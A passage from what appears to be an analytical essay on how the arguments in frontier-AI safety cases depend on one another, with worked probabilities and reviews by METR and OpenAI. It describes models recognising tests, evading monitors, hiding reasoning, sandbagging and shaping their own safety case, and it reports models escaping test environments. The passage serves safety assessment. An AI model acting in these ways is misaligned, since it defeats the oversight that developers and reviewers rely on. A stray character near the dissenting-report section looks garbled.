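| Impact | Confirming one leads to a change that makes another irrelevant | If the monitoring proves easy to evade and the developer replaces it, flaws in how staff tuned it no longer matter |
| Grouping | Several defeaters need to be assessed together | Capability tests, propensity tests and monitoring all depend on one simulated server |

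Only dependence in probability directly changes the joint doubt. The other kinds of dependence affect how the team should plan its work, sometimes considerably. Suppose a realistic rehearsal of a new attack would test both detection and shutdown, and would take an effort of 0.8. If we simply add the benefits, the rehearsal scores (0.83 + 0.68) / 0.8, or 1.89, which is higher than the score for either investigation alone. A team that ranked the two defeaters separately would start with detection and might never consider the rehearsal.

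The paper leaves a method for handling interdependent defeaters to later work. It suggests building a small safety case that contains such defeaters and comparing techniques on it.

### Missing links in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network, which Littlewood and Wright used for their two-legged argument, is an obvious technique to try. Arrows between its nodes show which facts depend on which, so each missing arrow is an assumption that a reviewer can question.

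For the invented example, a developer could draw one node for "the model recognises tests", with arrows to all three legs and none between the legs. This means that the legs depend on each other only through this common cause. A reviewer might object that a highly skilled model could defeat both the inability leg and the safeguard leg without recognising any tests. The developer would then have to add an arrow or another common cause, or explain why neither is necessary.

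The difficulty is that someone has to provide many probabilities. If every fact is either true or false, a node with k arrows pointing to it needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of true and false among the facts it depends on.

| Network | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
| Three legs, no arrows | 3 |
| Three legs, all connected to each other | 7 |
| Three legs and one common cause | 7 |
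| Three legs and seven common causes | 391 |
| The same, with a "noisy-OR" shortcut | 31 |
| Eight claims, all connected to each other | 255 |

The earlier checklist for AI legs has seven possible common causes, and modelling their effects in full would take 391 probabilities, more than anyone could sensibly estimate. *Assessing confidence* mentions the noisy-OR as one way to model such relationships. It needs only 31 probabilities, because each common cause gets its own probability of making a leg wrong and the formula assumes that the causes act independently. If one cause would defeat the leg with a probability of 80% and another with 50%, the probability with both present is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, leaving aside any other reason the leg might be wrong. A reviewer looking at the arrows won't see the independence assumption, because it is in the formula.

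The counts for seven common causes are also correct only if no arrows connect the causes. Seven causes form 21 pairs, so some of the missing arrows are probably mistakes. For example, as a model becomes more capable, it presumably also gets better at recognising tests.

A network can't reveal a common cause that nobody thought of, because a missing node leaves no visible gap. It is also harder to check by hand than a sum or a product, which according to *Assessing confidence* is simple enough for non-technical decision-makers to verify. A small network covering the legs and the two or three most worrying common causes is probably the best compromise. The developer can list the other causes beside it and explain why it left each one out.

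### What current review practices would allow

#### METR's checklist

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists ten assumptions that METR expected its assessment to rely on. METR asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and to explain its answer briefly. One assumption was that no training had silently reduced the model's dangerous capabilities. Another was that the model had never been seen underperforming on purpose during training, and that monitoring would have caught it if it had done so. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

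METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and then tried to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. The answers have not been published.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

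That one correction affected more than one leg. Anthropic had made an inability claim, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write down its reasoning about misaligned goals, especially after such training. It concluded that Anthropic might be overconfident in its conclusions about the model's propensities and the reliability of monitoring, both of which drew on the inability claim.

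METR found this connection by following up on an answer, since none of the ten checklist items covers how the claims depend on each other. The checklist deals with assumptions one at a time, so reviewers could use it to examine dependence but would have to trace the connections themselves. It would help a lot to add one question to each item: "Which claims would you have to withdraw if this assumption were false?" METR came close to asking this elsewhere in the review, where it recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical to the conclusion.

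#### OpenAI's dissenting report

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 require someone who did not write the safety case to write a dissenting report on any holes in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected training takes effect.

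卜 mentions no requirement to analyse dependence, but a dissenting report would be a good place to do it. Authors who wrote the legs separately may never have compared their assumptions, whereas a dissenter reads all the legs together and has a reason to look for a fault that would invalidate several at once. This works less well if the dissenter shares the authors' blind spots, which is more likely if they are on the same team. The Chinese wording could mean a member of the same team or of another one.

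The errors of reviewers who hold vetoes can also depend on each other. A flawed case passes only if every reviewer misses the flaw. If three reviewers each miss it 30% of the time, all three miss it 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 30% of the time if they rely on the same document and the same dissenting report.

#### Making understanding part of the decision

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* comes closest to addressing dependence directly. It raises the concern that polished documents, increasingly written with AI, no longer prove that anybody understands the system. It proposes that the decision-maker write a "personal understanding statement", a short argument that they understand the safety case well enough to decide. The statement includes a register of what they don't understand, noting for each item whether the decision depends on it.

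The method also includes questions for finding defeaters. One is whether evidence for one part of the case contradicts, weakens or strengthens another part. This is a question about dependence, although the method doesn't label it as one. In the RobotCorp trial, it revealed that the case used DeepMind's inability argument to build confidence while describing that argument as flawed elsewhere. The paper recommends removing the inability argument from the next version.

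The proposal offers no way to estimate or bound the dependence it is used to find. Four people worked on the trial for twelve weeks, with support from a research lead and the method's developer. They considered the case too immature for a confidence analysis, and nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding they designed.

An AI agent inside a company might influence its own safety case, for instance by making it too complex for anyone to follow. If the model under review helps to draft the arguments about its skills, its safeguards and its intentions, its involvement is a common cause that could affect every leg of the case. One proposed test is whether the decision-maker can defend the case without automated help.

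#### Safety cases that start earlier

Dependence would be easier to deal with if developers began their safety cases at the design stage, as Feakins and colleagues at the University of York recommend, though developers might still not deal with it. A developer who starts the case before training could record that the same data will shape both the model and its monitor while there is still time to use different data. By release, the developer can usually only report the problem.

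#### Laws and standards

Car safety has dependent failure analysis, but for frontier AI, *Assessing confidence* reported in 2025 that its authors knew of no standardised guidelines on how developers should assess confidence in a safety case, let alone the dependence between its arguments.

Developers have general legal duties to assess risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers AI management. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Discovering that two legs share a fault would be such a condition, so a regulator could reasonably ask about dependence under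 the existing wording.

### A filled-in entry

A developer could start by writing a short entry for each pair of legs, which would give reviewers something definite to check. This requires no new notation or law. The following entry covers the inability and safeguard legs of the invented example, with a target of 1% for the probability that both are wrong.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legs | Inability (10% doubt) and safeguard (5% doubt), for the current model and server |
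| Shared assumption | The capability tests brought out the model's best performance. The inability leg relies on this directly. The safeguard leg relies on it because staff tuned the monitoring to the skills they saw in those tests. |
| Evidence for separation | Two of the five points of safeguard doubt concern mistakes in setting up the isolation, which have nothing to do with the model. A log of the setup and a check by an engineer from another team support this. There is no evidence of separation for the other three points. |
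| Dependence claimed | If the safeguard leg is wrong, the inability leg is wrong with a probability of 40% (10% after a setup mistake, 60% if the model evades the monitoring). The joint doubt is 2%. |
| Worst case | 5% |
| Break-even value | The 40% would have to be 20% or lower to meet the target. |
| Result | Target not met |
| Reopen if | The model does something in real use that it failed to do in the capability tests, or the developer changes the model or the monitoring. |

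A reviewer can check the arithmetic without access to the model, and can see that the 60% matters most and is supported only by an expert's opinion.

The entry also shows how the developer could reduce the joint doubt. The developer could argue that the 60% should be about 27%, which would bring the joint doubt down to 1%. That would take strong evidence, since a model that evades the monitoring has proved more skilful than expected. The developer could instead add a network block that works whatever the model's skills. Suppose this reduces the doubt about evasion from 3% to 0.5%. The joint doubt is then 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.60, or 0.5%. Even if the inability leg were certain to be wrong whenever the model got past the block, the joint doubt would be only 0.7%, so the new entry would meet the target without relying on the 60%, which nobody can check.

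The last field prevents an old entry from supporting a new model by default. RobotCorp's safety case has a similar rule. Its main claim expires after three months, and if the company moves to a newer version of Gemini, it must revalidate the case before the agent may add code to its products again.

Such entries should also go to customers who build on the model. In its inability argument, DeepMind assumed the kind of oversight that exists inside Google, but as the RobotCorp study points out, a customer acquires the AI without that oversight. Makers of car and railway components already tell customers the conditions under which their safety claims hold. For an AI model, those conditions could include any assumption that two legs share.

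### Objections to written entries

Each entry takes work, mostly in gathering the evidence for separation, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of claims. But a developer needs entries only for legs whose combination it wants to take credit for. In the invented example, that means one entry for each of the three pairs and one for all three legs together, because the pairs don't determine the joint doubt for all three. A developer who claims no more than the 5% that the safeguard leg provides alone needs no entries about dependence.

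False precision is a more serious concern, but the worst case and the break-even value reduce it because neither requires an estimate of the dependence. A board that distrusts the 40% can still discuss whether the true figure is likely to be below 20%. *Assessing confidence* also advises stating the chance of harm instead of the chance of safety, because people take more risks when they hear the reassuring version. "A 2% chance that both legs are wrong" is therefore better than "98% confidence".

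A developer who knows the break-even value also knows what estimate the safety case needs. If the limit is 20%, the author may find reasons to settle on 18%. The developer could make this harder by collecting the experts' probabilities before anyone calculates the limit, and by keeping every dated version of the entry for reviewers. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. A record of such predictions would help reviewers judge whether a developer's estimates tend to be too optimistic. Even with these measures, a developer could still choose experts who are likely to agree with it.

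Many reviewers can't check whether the evidence in an entry is true. Even with confidential material, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models. Public authorities may also lack the staff to check evidence. According to a figure cited in *Assessing confidence*, fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States go to work for the government. Reviewers without access can still see that a field is empty, or that two legs cite the same test. For the rest, they depend on auditors with access, whom OpenAI promises in its guidelines, and on employees willing to speak up.

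Recent events at OpenAI suggest that employees' warnings may not always have an effect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal from OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. The three are parties to a dispute, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. But if they are right, someone writing a dissenting report may hesitate to say that two legs rest on the same untested assumption,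 particularly when a release depends on it.
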